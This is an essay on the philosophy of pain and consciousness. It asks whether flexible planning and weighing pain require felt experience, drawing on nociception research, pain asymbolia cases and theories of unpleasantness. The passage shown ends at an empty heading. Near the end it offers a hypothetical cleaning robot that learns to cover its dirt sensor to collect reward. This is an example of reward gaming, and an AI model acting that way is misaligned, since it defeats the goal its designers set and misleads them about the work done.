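# Is phenomenal consciousness required for flexible planning and for weighing pain?

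## What is being asked, and the three answers

Philosophers and scientists disagree about whether a creature must have experiences to plan ahead, and whether it must feel pain as bad in order to weigh pain against the other things it wants. Their disagreement bears on which animals can suffer.

A cook accidentally puts a palm on a hot plate, and the arm jerks back before the burn starts to hurt. A few seconds later, the cook has to decide what to do next. The cook could hold the hand under the cold tap or save the pan before the sauce burns. If a child is reaching for the handle, the cook could grab the pan with the burnt hand and bear the pain until the child is safe.

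### Nociception and pain

Moncoucy, Dołęga and colleagues (2025), in *The value of consciousness*, use the same accident to distinguish a reaction from a feeling, since the hand leaves the stove before the burning pain begins. Nociceptors, nerve endings that respond to harmful heat, cold or pressure, start the withdrawal. Morrison, Perini and Dunham (2013), in *Facets and mechanisms of adaptive pain behavior*, put the firing threshold of heat-sensitive nociceptors at about 38 to 42 °C, while the proteins in tissue begin to break down at about 45 °C. The nociceptors can therefore signal a risk of damage before the skin is harmed. Their signal travels to the spinal cord, where circuits drive the muscles that pull the limb away.

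Pain takes longer, and it comes in two waves. In *The Fine Tuning of Pain Thresholds*, Plaghki, Decruynaere and colleagues (2010) heated people's skin with a laser, filmed it with an infrared camera, and calculated that the nerve fibres behind the first pain conduct at about 13 metres per second and those behind the second at 0.8. Over a metre of nerve, the fast signal takes less than a tenth of a second and the slow one more than a second, and the brain then has to process each signal.

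In people who are awake, the withdrawal reflex closely tracks the thresholds at which they report pain. *Investigations into an overlooked early component of painful nociceptive withdrawal reflex responses* notes that this is partly why researchers study it. But anaesthetised animals also pull their limbs away from heat and pressure, according to the experiments that Morrison and colleagues review. If anaesthesia removes feeling, then the reflex does not require feeling.

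Nociception is the detection and signalling of actual or threatened bodily damage, whether or not anyone feels it. The International Association for the Study of Pain (IASP), whose wording the World Health Organization has adopted, revised its definition of pain in 2020. *The Revised IASP definition of pain* (Raja, Carr and colleagues, 2020) describes pain, by contrast, as "an unpleasant sensory and emotional experience" that goes with actual or potential tissue damage, or that resembles the experience such damage brings. The notes to the definition add that activity in sensory neurons alone is not enough to infer pain.

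On this definition, an unfelt pain is a contradiction. *2017 Report on Consciousness and Moral Patienthood* (Muehlhauser 2017) likewise holds that nociception can be unconscious but pain cannot. This threatens to make half of the question trivial, because no creature could weigh a pain without having an experience. It remains open whether an unfelt state could play the same role as pain, carrying the same information about damage and counting just as heavily against an action.

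To ask this question without assuming an answer, we need a word for the negative character of a state, whether or not anyone feels it. That word is "valence", which writers use in two ways. Moncoucy and colleagues use it for the positive or negative tone of an experience. Paul and Mendl (2025), in *Tackling challenges in the study of animal emotions*, keep "feelings" for the conscious part and use "valence" without implying that the animal experiences anything. The second usage is better here because the first builds an answer into the definition. The second also allows two narrower terms. Felt badness is negative valence that a subject experiences, such as the unpleasantness of the burn (philosophers disagree about what that unpleasantness consists in). A computed cost is a negative quantity that a system uses to choose between actions, whether or not the system feels it, such as the penalty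 that a navigation program assigns to toll roads.

### Feeling something and having it available

The ambiguity of "conscious" has caused a good deal of trouble. Block (1995), in *On a confusion about a function of consciousness*, separated two meanings, and most later writers have kept his terms. A state is phenomenally conscious when there is something it is like to be in it. Block admits that he cannot define this without circularity, so he points to examples such as seeing, tasting and being in pain. Other writers use "qualia" for the felt qualities themselves, such as the redness of red or the sting of a burn.

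A state is access-conscious when its content is ready for use in reasoning and in the rational control of action and speech. Block does not require speech, because he wants to allow that chimpanzees can have access-conscious states. In the kitchen example, the throbbing in the cook's palm is phenomenal. The information that the right palm is burned is access-conscious once the cook can use it to reason that the left hand should take the pan and to shout for someone to turn off the gas.

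Block thinks phenomenal and access consciousness can occur separately. He describes someone deep in conversation who realises at noon that a pneumatic drill has been digging up the street outside for some time. He thinks the person was hearing the noise all along, and that at noon it also became available for thought. Not everyone will accept that interpretation, and Fitch, Allen and Roskies (2025), in *The evolutionary functions of consciousness*, caution that the distinction is conceptual and that the two may be aspects of a single biological phenomenon.

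The distinction matters here because a planner almost trivially needs access to information about damage. A cook who could not use the fact that a plate is hot could not plan around it. Block objects that people notice this obvious function of access and then credit it to feeling. He does not say that feeling has no function. It is reasonable to hypothesize that information becomes available for reasoning because someone feels it, but that hypothesis needs its own argument.

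### Reflex, habit and planning

The jerk of the arm is a reflex, an inborn response to a fixed kind of stimulus. People can't unlearn it, although they can sometimes hold it back.

Once a habit has been learned, the situation triggers it, largely regardless of what the action will achieve. Suppose the cook has always kept a wet cloth to the left of the stove. After the burn, the cook reaches left for it, despite knowing that someone moved it last week.

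In flexible planning, the planner uses a model of the world to predict each action's outcome, compares the outcomes, and changes course when goals or circumstances change. The cook who is on the way to the tap and turns back because of the child is planning in this sense.

A habit and a plan can look identical from the outside, so psychologists use a test to tell them apart. They train an animal to perform an action for a particular food, then let it eat its fill of that food. According to *Indicators and Criteria of Consciousness in Animals and Intelligent Machines*, an animal that was acting for the outcome soon stops performing the action, because the outcome has lost its value, while an animal acting from habit carries on. *Hierarchical Action Control* adds that a goal-directed action must also change when it no longer causes the outcome. Dolan and Dayan (2013), in *Goals and Habits in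 the Brain*, suspect that the two modes are ends of a spectrum. An animal that passes the test has shown that it acts for outcomes, but not that it can compare several futures that have never happened, as the cook does.

Planning and weighing negative valence are also separate capacities, although the title question joins them. One might require phenomenal consciousness even if the other does not.

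Planning without felt badness is at least imaginable. Chalmers, in *Sentience and Moral Status*, describes "philosophical Vulcans", named after the unemotional aliens of *Star Trek*. They perceive and think consciously but never experience pleasure, pain, happiness or suffering. Chalmers argues that they could still pursue goals, such as advancing science, because they judge them important. Some philosophers doubt that anything could move such a being to act. If Chalmers is right, the case suggests that a planner could do without felt badness. It leaves open whether a planner could do without experience of any kind, because Vulcans are conscious.

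Conversely, an animal might weigh harm against benefit with very little planning. Morrison and colleagues mention rats that keep foraging in sub-zero cold, presumably because the food is worth more to them than the risk to their tissues. The rats somehow weigh cold against hunger, but that leaves open whether they picture the meal they will find and whether they feel the cold as bad. Some theorists do link planning with weighing harm. *Consciousness at sea* describes their view that valence evolved as a common currency, a single graded scale for comparing unlike options.

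### What "required" can mean

"Planning requires feeling" means that there is no planning without feeling, but this claim can be much stronger or weaker depending on what "there is no" means.

If planning required feeling in the conceptual sense, planning without feeling would be a contradiction, like a triangle with four sides. Pain conceptually requires experience if the IASP's definition is right, and *The Challenge of “Defining” Emotions* likewise rejects the notion of an unfelt pain. Philosophers often test conceptual claims about feeling by imagining zombies, beings that match a conscious one in function, or in every physical respect, but have no experience.

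Something is impossible in the natural sense if it can be described without contradiction but the laws of nature rule it out. A signal that travels faster than light is an example.

The biological sense is much weaker. It means that evolved brains happen to use feeling to plan flexibly and weigh pain, and could not do either without it.

An example from Block shows how far apart these senses are. A hydraulic computer calculates with water and stops if it is drained. An electrical computer can perform the same operations, step for step, without water. The hydraulic machine needs its water, even though computing without water involves no contradiction and breaks no law of nature. Block adds that it would be a mistake to conclude from the electrical machine that the water in the hydraulic one does nothing. Feeling could likewise play a causal role in every human plan, while some differently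 built planner works without it. The requirement would then hold in the biological sense but fail in the other two.

A conceptual requirement implies a natural one, and a natural requirement implies a biological one, but the reverse implications do not hold. Different evidence would refute each claim. A coherent description of an unfeeling planner would refute the conceptual claim. Refuting the natural claim requires an unfeeling planner that the laws of nature allow, whether or not anyone has built it. Only facts about evolved brains could refute the biological claim.

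Writers sometimes mix these senses. Moncoucy and colleagues grant that the abilities they connect with experience could exist without it, but they call this a logical possibility, not a nomological one (one that the laws of nature permit). That amounts to a claim in the natural sense. Yet one way they say such a case could arise is through a different evolutionary history, which need not break any law of nature. Their evidence is about how brains like ours turned out, so it supports the biological claim much better than the natural one. A forum essay, *the motivational regress why evolution made us conscious*, more carefully limits its thesis to brains with the evolutionary history of humans and grants that chess engines choose their moves by a preset objective.

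### The three answers

The necessity claim is that flexible planning and the weighing of pain require phenomenal consciousness. Moncoucy and colleagues defend a version in which a creature that merely detected damage would have no reason to care about its body in the long run, and the felt badness of pain provides that reason.

The dispensability claim says that flexible planning and weighing pain can both occur without phenomenal consciousness. Paul and Mendl take this position on valenced states in animals. They think these states need not be conscious to function, though they consider it quite possible that many animals do have feelings.

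The identity claim is that felt badness consists entirely in playing a certain role in evaluation and planning. If so, the role could not go on without the feeling, just as lightning could not strike without an electrical discharge.

Some of the disagreement disappears once the parties say which sense of "required" they mean. Someone who thinks consciousness is biologically necessary doesn't contradict someone who thinks it is conceptually dispensable. Both could accept all of Block's story about the water.

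### Why the answer matters

People can observe an animal's behaviour and physiology, but they cannot observe its suffering directly. Sinmez, van den Hoven and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Metazoan Nervous Systems*, stress how little this evidence establishes by itself, since an animal may avoid something because of nociception, fear, learning or the way its reflexes are wired. They also cite a systematic review of 20 tools for assessing pain in farm animals, in which 13 rested on evidence of low or very low strength. Raja and colleagues report a related worry from philosophers whom the IASP consulted, that the association's older definition confused what it is to be in pain with how to tell that someone is. The IASP's new notes state that an inability to communicate does not rule out pain in a human or another animal.

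Getting the inference right matters for how we treat fish. Fitch and colleagues observe that fish have very few legal protections, often because of an unsupported belief that they cannot feel pain. Muehlhauser writes that if a fish is not conscious, he is not sure he cares whether its preferences are satisfied, any more than he cares whether a chess computer wins.

Suppose careful experiments show a fish weighing the risk of injury against food, and revising its choice when the food loses its value. If the necessity claim holds for evolved brains in general, this is strong evidence that the fish feels something. If it holds only for brains much like ours, the evidence is weaker, because a fish brain might produce the same behaviour in another way. If the dispensability claim is true, the behaviour could occur without feeling, and we would need further evidence, perhaps from the fish's neural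 anatomy, to conclude that it suffers.

Sinmez and colleagues adopt a working rule for mechanisms that an artificial system could also have without independent evidence of experience. By this rule, finding such a mechanism in an animal suggests that the animal processes information or adjusts its behaviour, but isn't enough to show that it feels anything. That is a sensible precaution if feeling is something beyond the function. If the identity claim is true, however, a fish or a machine that fully played the right role would thereby feel bad, and the hard part would be specifying that role exactly.

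## What makes pain bad to the one who feels it

Specifying that role requires some idea of what felt badness is. Pain is the natural place to look, because some patients with brain damage still seem to feel an injury but no longer find it unpleasant.

### The sensory and affective parts of pain

The pain from the cook's burn has a location (the right palm), a quality (burning rather than stabbing) and a strength. Researchers call these features the sensory part of pain, and they call its unpleasantness the affective part. The two usually rise and fall together, so the cook would have no reason to think of them as separate.

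*Pain suffering and the self* (Gerrans, 2024) describes how the brain processes the sensation of pain and the distress it causes along partly separate routes. One route carries signals of damage to the somatosensory cortex, which maps the body, and to the insula, a fold of cortex deep in the side of the brain. Another also reaches the insula but continues to the limbic system, which is important for emotion, and to the prefrontal cortex. Distress seems to depend on the front of the insula and part of the anterior cingulate cortex, on the brain's inner surface. Morphine suppresses activity in these regions at doses too low to alter the sensory side of pain. Gerrans also cites an experiment by Tania Singer and colleagues in which women either received a mild shock to the wrist or watched their partner receive one. Both conditions activated the front of the insula and part of the anterior cingulate,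 but only the women's own shocks activated the back of the insula and the somatosensory cortex.

The brain doesn't fully separate the sensation of pain from its unpleasantness. Seeing severe wounds can also activate sensory regions, and so can ostracism, which injures no tissue. Gerrans therefore rejects the idea of two self-contained modules and thinks pain arises from activity across a network. Even so, the unpleasantness could vary a lot while the sensation stays much the same.

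### Pain asymbolia

In 1928 Paul Schilder and Erwin Stengel described a patient who barely reacted when they pricked, pinched or struck her. They called the condition pain asymbolia. Griffith and Kind quote Schilder and Stengel's notes in *Pain Asymbolia is Not Pain* (2023), which describe a patient who laughed contentedly, said that it hurt, and stretched the hand further towards the examiner. A patient in a 1937 report said that it hurt a bit but was nothing to be bothered about.

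In the most careful study, from 1988, Marcelo Berthier and two colleagues examined six patients who were alert and cooperative, had no dementia or psychiatric history, and could still perceive pain. All six had damage in the region of the insula and the parietal operculum, a neighbouring flap of cortex. The researchers pinched them, pricked them, applied painful heat and bent their joints too far. None of the patients pulled away or got angry, and some laughed, but their hearts still sped up and they still sweated, as people normally do.

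Berthier's team also gave three of the patients electric shocks of increasing strength. On average, the patients first called the shock painful at 5.1 milliamps, compared with 3.9 for five healthy people. But the gap between the first painful shock and the first intolerable one was more than 600% larger in the patients. This suggests that they noticed pain at roughly the usual point and did not mind it, although with only three patients and five controls, it is hard to rule out that their sensation was also somewhat dull.

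Their indifference extended beyond pain. *Pains that Don't Hurt* (Bain, 2014) cites case reports in which patients did not flinch when investigators threatened them with hammers and knives, and some put their fingers into flames. One man recognised the horn of a lorry bearing down on him but did nothing, and narrowly escaped injury. Patients even seemed worse at learning to avoid harm than people who have never been able to feel pain.

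These cases are limited evidence because there are very few of them and the patients' reports conflict. Two patients in a 1948 study insisted that a pinprick did not hurt, even when it drew blood. A woman told Schilder and Stengel that a prick to her hand hurt, but added that she didn't know what it really was and that maybe her heart hurt. Many of the patients also had aphasia, which impairs the use or understanding of language. Griffith and Kind conclude that asymbolia is probably a symptom of several different conditions, and that philosophers should stop citing it as an example of pain without unpleasantness.

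They are right about the quality of the evidence, but their conclusion is a little too strong. Strokes and tumours can damage several brain functions at once, so it is unsurprising that damage in this area often affects language too. Griffith and Kind acknowledge rare cases with little or no aphasia. A single well-documented patient would show that the sensation can occur without the unpleasantness. The old reports may not include an indisputable case, and Bain makes his own conclusions conditional on the syndrome being real.

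People also disagree about whether to call this sensation pain. The IASP defines pain as unpleasant, so by its definition these patients are not in pain. But all that matters here is that they feel something when the needle goes in and that it doesn't seem unpleasant.

Patients have given similar reports after surgery. In an anterior cingulotomy, a surgeon destroys a small part of the anterior cingulate cortex to relieve chronic pain. Moncoucy and colleagues note that patients tend to say afterwards that they can still sense where their injuries are but no longer care. People whose chronic pain was treated with lobotomy, in which surgeons cut connections to the prefrontal cortex, said much the same.

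But lobotomised patients still winced and complained loudly when someone pricked them. Bain thinks they had lost their anxiety about their chronic pain, but that the pain itself may have been as unpleasant as before. If cingulotomy works the same way, it is weaker evidence than asymbolia that pain can lose its unpleasantness while the sensation remains.

### What the patients have lost

Nikola Grahek, whose book *Feeling Pain and Being in Pain* made asymbolia famous among philosophers, accepted the patients' reports as accurate. He thought that normal pain has several components, and that the patients' pain has lost the one that makes it unpleasant and moves people to act. This explains why patients laugh and don't pull their hand away, but not why the man ignored the lorry's horn. He wasn't in pain when he heard it, and people who have never felt pain still try to get out of the way of lorries,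 so a missing component of pain can't explain his behaviour.

Klein argues in *What pain asymbolia really shows* that asymbolics have lost a general capacity to care about their bodily integrity. Someone who doesn't care what happens to their body has no reason to dodge a hammer or heed a warning. Bain reads Klein as holding that the pain is still unpleasant, and objects that this doesn't explain why the patients deny that it is unpleasant or why they don't grimace. It is also unclear why not caring about your body would stop you from minding an unpleasant feeling.

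Bain combines the two ideas. He agrees with Klein that the patients no longer care about their bodies, and argues that this is why their pain is no longer unpleasant. You won't be afraid when a rock falls towards a vase unless you care about the vase. Likewise, he thinks, damage to your body can't strike you as bad unless you care about your body. Frédérique de Vignemont has offered counterexamples to this link between pain and care, but Klein (2017), in *Pain, care, and the body*, considers them weak. Bain's account covers both the pinpricks and the lorry, which is an advantage over Grahek's and Klein's, but it depends on a particular theory of what unpleasantness is.

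Gerrans thinks that the patients don't experience the pain as their own. He compares asymbolia with depersonalisation, a condition in which people feel detached from their own experiences and some say that their pain might as well be someone else's. In *Pain Asymbolia as Depersonalization for Pain Experience* (2020), he attributed this detachment to reduced activity in the front of the insula. By 2024 he placed the main fault in the back of the insula, where he thinks the brain damage in asymbolia is. He suggests that this region combines signals from the body into a model of a single bodily self. If it fails to attribute the signal of an injury to that self, later stages of processing don't assess how much the injury matters. His account is plausible, but he could relocate the fault and keep much of the theory, which suggests that the evidence does not yet constrain it very tightly.

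### Three theories of unpleasantness

Bain's theory, evaluativism, has two parts, which he sets out in *Evaluativist Accounts of Pain's Unpleasantness*. The first is that being in pain means having an experience, from the inside, that represents part of your body as being in a certain condition, such as being damaged. The second is that the pain is unpleasant if the experience also represents that condition as bad for you. A worse pain represents the condition as worse. Brian Cutter and Michael Tye hold a version of this theory too. Evaluativists think it explains why pain gives people a reason to act, rather than merely causing them to act. The cook's palm seems to be in a bad state, and that is a good reason to put it under the tap.

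But suppose the cook takes a painkiller, which does nothing for the burn. If the unpleasantness is only a message that the palm is in a bad state, the cook seems to be getting rid of the message without fixing the problem it reports. Critics of evaluativism strengthen this objection by comparing pain with belief. If you correctly believe that you are seriously ill, the illness is bad for you, and losing sleep over it may be too, but the belief doesn't seem bad for you in itself. The critics ask why an experience with the same message should be.

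Bain (2017), in *Why Take Painkillers?*, considers the reply that pain's unpleasantness is bad for us because we want it to stop. He finds this unsatisfying, since babies probably have no desires about their own experiences, yet their pain is surely bad for them. His alternative is that perceiving something differs from believing it. When you see a red apple, it seems to be there in front of you in a way that it doesn't when you merely believe there is one in the next room. In pain, the bad state of your body is present to you in a similar way, and he finds it much more plausible that this is bad in itself. He admits that "present" is a metaphor that still needs spelling out. He adds that people take painkillers partly because they have an ordinary desire to be rid of the unpleasantness.

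Imperativists compare pain to a command. In *Pain as Reasons*, Martínez takes the command to be to see to it that some particular bodily damage does not exist. For Klein, it is to protect a part of the body with a certain priority, for example by keeping weight off an ankle. He uses this command to explain pain but not suffering, which he suggests in *Pain vs Suffering* might be a second command, to get rid of the sensation. Barlassina and Hayward, whom Martínez (2022) criticises, place the command in the unpleasant experience itself, with the content "Less of U!", where U is that same experience.

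People can ignore commands, which is a problem for the view that pains are commands. Bain points out that a child may order you to stand up without making you at all inclined to do it. If a police officer gives the order, you will probably obey, but that's because you want to avoid arrest. Asymbolia looks like a real case of a command that doesn't motivate the person who receives it, and *Imperativism*, a post defending the theory, counts pains that don't motivate as the most serious kind of objection to it.

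Klein answers that a command from one's own body normally has authority. According to Griffith and Kind, he compares a person with pain asymbolia to someone who hears a police officer shout "Stop or I'll shoot!" and doesn't realise the officer is talking to them. This accounts for the patients quite well, but it means that the command no longer motivates anyone by itself, because they also have to care about the body it concerns.

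Painkillers are a problem for most imperativists too, because taking one does nothing to protect the ankle. Martínez replies that pain is bad because of its effects. It makes its own goal a higher priority for you and interferes with whatever else you wanted to do, so you have a reason to stop it. Bain asks us to imagine a man near the end of his life, walking along a beach and waiting for the sunset. In one version he steps on a sharp stone, which hurts intensely for a moment, and he misses the sunset. In the other he misses it because he hears a rustle in the bushes. The interruption is the same and neither event does lasting harm, but the evening with the stone seems slightly worse, and it is hard to see what could make it worse except how the pain felt. Barlassina and Hayward avoid the painkiller problem, since on their version taking a painkiller obeys the pain's command.

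On the desire view, a pain is unpleasant because the person who has it wants it not to be happening. They must want this for its own sake, not just so that they can get back to work. This would explain why people take painkillers, since they want the pain itself to stop.

Bain doubts that people in pain want to be rid of the sensation itself. Suppose someone in agony shouts that they want the pain to stop. If you gave them morphine that removed all the unpleasantness but left the sensation, they would presumably say that you had given them what they wanted. If you gave them a drug that replaced the pain with an equally unpleasant itch, they would say that you had misunderstood. So they wanted the unpleasantness to stop, and it's difficult to see how that unpleasantness could consist in wanting something else to stop.

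A defender of the desire view could answer that morphine removes the desire, and that someone who no longer wants anything to change is as content as someone who got what they wanted. On this view, the itch is a new sensation that they want to end. This answer is reasonable, but most people would still say they want a pain to stop because it is unpleasant, not the other way round.

Murat Aydede, Matthew Fulkerson and Hilla Jacobson defend a different version, in which the desire is about the body. The cook wants the palm not to be damaged, and the pain is bad because it involves the frustration of that desire. But a nerve disorder can make a healthy foot hurt. The person's desire for an undamaged foot is then satisfied, yet the pain is no less bad. One possible reply is that the experience represents the foot as being in a state that frustrates the person's desires. Bain says this is very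 nearly evaluativism.

### Could an unfelt state meet the conditions?

As their defenders state them, all three theories start from an experience, so an unfelt state doesn't meet their first condition. That doesn't settle much, because the wording assumes that pain is felt. It is more useful to look at what each theory adds to the sensation to make it unpleasant, and to ask whether that ingredient could occur by itself.

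A state could probably represent damage as bad without anyone feeling it. Cutter and Tye explain representation in terms of tracking. Roughly, a state represents damage as very bad if, in the conditions in which our ancestors evolved, it occurred when and because something was very bad for the body. They identify the relevant states by their role in producing a lot of damage-avoiding behaviour. Their account doesn't mention feeling, but Bain's reply about painkillers requires someone to experience the badness. An unfelt state might represent the same badness, but being in it would be no worse than having the belief about the illness.

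Commands seem even easier to separate from feeling. Martínez describes how pain adds a goal to a ranking and demotes the goals below it, and a system could presumably reorder its goals without experiencing anything. An unfelt signal could carry even the command "Less of U!" and trigger its own suppression.

If a desire is what makes pain bad, whether that badness requires consciousness depends on what the desire is about. Bain notes that a desire can go unsatisfied while a person is unconscious and feels nothing. An unfelt record of damage could therefore exist alongside an unfelt desire for the damage to end. But a desire for an experience to end has nothing to be about if there is no experience.

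So in most versions, the ingredient that is supposed to make pain unpleasant could occur without feeling. If something separate made the state conscious, the dispensability claim would be easy to defend. A defender of the identity claim has to say that the right ingredient, fully specified, already amounts to feeling bad. Cutter and Tye are sympathetic to something like this, because they think how an experience feels consists in what it represents, but they have to explain why a belief that represents the same thing doesn't hurt.

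### Can valence be unconscious?

Mark Solms, a neuropsychologist, asks how anyone could have a feeling without feeling it. If "valence" means felt badness, he is obviously right. But Piotr Winkielman and Kent Berridge have argued that some emotions are unconscious and can guide behaviour as positive or negative states do. They rely partly on experiments about unconscious liking. If "valence" leaves open whether a state is felt, their claim is not contradictory. It could still be false, and only evidence about actual brains can settle that.

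McClelland (2026), in *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness*, thinks we can assess valence without settling who is conscious. He draws an analogy with colour vision in sharks. To experience colour, a shark would have to represent it both visually and consciously. Sharks lack the cone cells needed to tell colours apart, so we can conclude that they don't experience colour, even if we have no idea whether they are conscious. Similarly, a system cannot suffer if it has no states that represent things as good or bad in the right way. McClelland doubts that anyone can find out whether AI systems have experiences, and he proposes that developers avoid building systems with valenced states.

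This doesn't require unconscious valence to exist. McClelland says that even if Solms is right, we can still look for states that would be positive or negative if they were conscious. He thinks we can do this because what makes a state conscious is different from what gives it its valence.

That last assumption is the weak point. Someone who accepts the identity claim will say that a state with everything required for felt badness is already felt, so we can't go on to ask what it would be like if it were conscious. Defenders of the necessity claim think that feeling gives a damage signal its weight. If they are right, a state might be neutral while unfelt and become bad only once someone feels it. McClelland's method is also hard to apply in practice. Biologists know what an eye needs to tell colours apart, but philosophers don't agree on whether badness requires an evaluation, a command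 or a desire, and a system could have one of these without the others. McClelland is probably right that these questions are more tractable than the question of consciousness, but his method can't give firm verdicts until someone answers them.

### From patients to unconscious systems

Moncoucy and colleagues use asymbolia to argue that felt valence has an important function. People with asymbolia detect damage to their bodies but don't mind it or protect themselves, so the unpleasantness of pain seems to make other people care about their bodies.

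But the lesion may have removed more than a feeling. Suppose the damaged part of the brain normally assesses how bad an injury is, and both the unpleasantness and the withdrawal of the hand depend on that assessment. A patient with damage there would feel the needle but not mind it or move. We would see the same thing whether the unpleasantness normally caused the withdrawal or was only another effect of the same process.

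To tell these possibilities apart, we would need someone whose brain still evaluated injuries normally but who felt nothing. Asymbolic patients, however, are awake and feel the needle. They get thirsty and drink, and at least some have other negative emotions. Asymbolia separates sensation from unpleasantness within a conscious person, so we can't learn from it what an unconscious system would lack.

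## The argument that a planner needs felt value

Some authors think a planner needs feelings before it can choose anything, because nothing else would give it a reason to prefer one future to another.

### The regress of reasons

The argument starts from an example in Hume's *Concerning Moral Sentiment*, in which a man is asked why he exercises. He says he wants to stay healthy, and when asked why, he says that sickness is painful. If he is then asked why he hates pain, he can't give a reason. Hume concludes that avoiding pain is an ultimate end. Reason can tell people how to reach their ultimate ends, but it can't supply them.

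The forum essay on the motivational regress applies this idea to the evolution of consciousness. Suppose an early human is running short of water, and lions often rest beside the nearest stream. A reflex won't solve her problem, so she has to plan. The part of her brain that plans receives the information that her water reserves are at 3 percent. Why should it do anything about that? She needs water to live, but then why should it care whether she lives? Any answer that names another goal invites the same question again. Set out as premises, the argument is roughly this:

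1. A flexible planner can question any goal.
2. Justifying one goal by another can't go on forever, so it must stop somewhere.
3. A bare report, such as "water reserves at 3 percent", doesn't move the planner, because it can ask why that matters.
4. So some signals must matter to the planner intrinsically.
5. A subject feels whatever matters to it intrinsically.

It follows that a flexible planner has feelings. If the argument works, it also applies to pain, since a planner could ignore a report of bodily damage unless the damage hurt.

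Premise 5 is the first to mention feeling. The essay supports this step with a self-model, a lasting representation of one body and one self that the planner identifies with. The planner then represents low water as "my thirst", which, according to the essay, is what feeling thirsty is. But a system could presumably record that a shortage is its own without feeling anything. Premise 5 needs better support, and two published papers offer some.

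### The phenomenal worthiness hypothesis

Cleeremans and Tallon-Baudry (2022), in *Consciousness matters*, propose that every experience has intrinsic value, positive or negative, for whoever has it. They argue that people do things because of the value of the experiences they expect to have. They call this the phenomenal worthiness hypothesis.

Their first example is a hospital patient who could get nutrients from a drip or from a meal. Both would restore the nutrients in the patient's blood, but eating seems to have a value that the drip lacks, even if the food is bad. They attribute this extra value to the experience of taste, smell and texture. They then consider a slug, which they presume isn't conscious. The slug values each food according to its nutrients, through instinct or learning. If the slug began to enjoy its food, it would have a second way of valuing food, which could conflict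 with the first.

This shows that nutrition doesn't fully explain what people want to eat, but not that the second value has to be felt. A slug could inherit a preference for sweet things unrelated to its current needs, and its preferences would then diverge from its nutritional interests whether or not it enjoyed anything.

Cleeremans and Tallon-Baudry also discuss reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. The reward is a number that the programmer defines. It drives everything the program does, but they point out that it isn't rewarding *for* the program. They compare the program to a person who can earn money but never spend it, and most people wouldn't work just to see their bank balance go up.

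The comparison is good, but it also supports the view that a planner doesn't need felt value. The person stops working because she wanted money only as a means to other things. The program has no other goals and keeps going, so it can still act and choose, whatever it lacks.

Survival doesn't easily explain why BASE jumpers parachute from cliffs and buildings. Cleeremans and Tallon-Baudry think jumpers value the thrill enough to override the safer choice, and that we can't understand such behaviour unless experiences are rewarding in themselves. They also suggest that some animal play might be a sign of consciousness, such as crows sledging on roofs and dogs dragging a plank up a snowy slope to ride down again.

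People surely jump for the thrill, but an animal could also do something biologically pointless because of a drive that it doesn't feel. Cleeremans and Tallon-Baudry themselves describe a measure called empowerment, which rewards an artificial agent for keeping as many future options open as possible. Such an agent would explore without any further reward, and we wouldn't have to assume that it enjoyed exploring. They respond that it is unclear how an agent without experience could assign value to information beyond basic exploration. That may be a hard problem for engineers, but its difficulty is weak evidence that only feeling could solve it.

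The hypothesis is also meant to explain how people compare very different things. You can choose between going for a walk with friends and staying at home to read, though the two experiences have little in common. Cleeremans and Tallon-Baudry suggest that the value attached to each experience puts them on a single scale, and that this shared scale contributes to the unity of consciousness. Whether brains use such a scale is a question for experiments, and the scale could in principle consist of unfelt numbers.

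They cite more direct support from a brain-imaging study by Lebreton and colleagues, in which people looked at faces, houses and paintings. Their brain activity reflected how much they liked each picture even when their task was to judge its age. This is good evidence that the brain evaluates things automatically. But the participants saw all the pictures consciously, so the study doesn't show whether the brain needs conscious experience to evaluate them.

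Cleeremans and Tallon-Baudry concede that valuation need not be conscious. Bacteria move towards nutrients, and researchers can model much reward-based choice without mentioning experience. But they maintain that only a conscious agent cares about the outcome. They also admit that their hypothesis has no satisfactory role for some negative experiences, such as chronic pain. This is a problem for anyone who wants to use the hypothesis to explain why pain has to feel bad.

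Cleeremans and Tallon-Baudry also borrow a thought experiment from the philosopher Charles Siewert, who asks whether you would give up all experience for a reward if you would otherwise carry on exactly as you do now. Most people would probably refuse, which suggests that they value experience for its own sake. But the offer assumes that someone without experience, a zombie, would still go to work, eat dinner and talk to their friends. Later in the same paper, Cleeremans and Tallon-Baudry write that zombies would have no motivation to do anything at all. If so, the exchange Siewert describes would be impossible. The thought experiment can still show what people value, but it doesn't support the claim that people need experience in order to act.

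### From signal to goal

Moncoucy and colleagues, who include Cleeremans and Tallon-Baudry, add an evolutionary history. An animal can't observe its own fitness, roughly its contribution to the next generation's gene pool, because fitness depends on facts the animal has no access to. It needs a proxy, and they think feelings evolved to be one. The unpleasantness of thirst signals that the animal's body is in a bad state and also motivates it to find water.

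A proxy is useful only if something responds to it. Moncoucy and colleagues therefore think that feelings evolved together with "consumer systems", the processes that use these signals for learning, memory, evaluation and the control of behaviour. They also suggest that a signal feels like something only because the right consumer systems use it. This fits badly with the regress argument, because if thirst becomes a feeling because the brain already uses the signal in certain ways, the feeling can't be what gets the brain to use it. The feeling and the brain's use of the signal could still be the same thing under different descriptions, but that would be a version of the identity claim.

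Moncoucy and colleagues argue that feelings later became goals themselves. Our ancestors had large brains that used a lot of energy, and they often struggled to find enough food, so enjoying sugar was useful. People now pursue the sweetness even when it harms them. Moncoucy and colleagues compare this to Goodhart's law, a principle from economics that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They describe consciousness as a runaway process, in which experiences that once tracked fitness began to motivate behaviour in their own right.

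Their case depends heavily on this later stage, because they agree with their critics that unconscious systems could in principle do the signalling. They argue that experience is more than a by-product, because people seek the experience itself. Someone who wants a pleasant evening is trying to recreate a feeling, and isn't usually trying to stimulate the opioid receptors in their brain.

But people can want something under one description and not another. A thirsty child who knows no chemistry wants water but not H2O, although water is H2O. Similarly, someone can want pleasure without thinking about receptors, even if the pleasure has no effects beyond those of the underlying brain activity.

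Cleeremans and Tallon-Baudry reject dualism and hold that brain activity entirely causes mental states, but they argue that experience can still affect behaviour. Several patterns of brain activity could produce the same mental state, and the person would act in the same way whichever pattern produced it. Following the philosopher Christian List, they conclude that the mental state, rather than the particular pattern, makes the difference to the action. This is a reasonable account of how a feeling could cause behaviour, but it would apply equally well to an unfelt state, such as a step in a program that runs on different kinds of computer.

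A measure can also become a target without being felt. Suppose an engineer rewards a cleaning robot whenever its sensor detects no dirt, and the robot learns to cover the sensor. The robot now pursues the signal at the expense of the cleanliness it was meant to track, much as people can pursue sweetness at the expense of nutrition. This gives us no reason to think the robot enjoys a reading of no dirt.

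### Does a planner have to question its goals?

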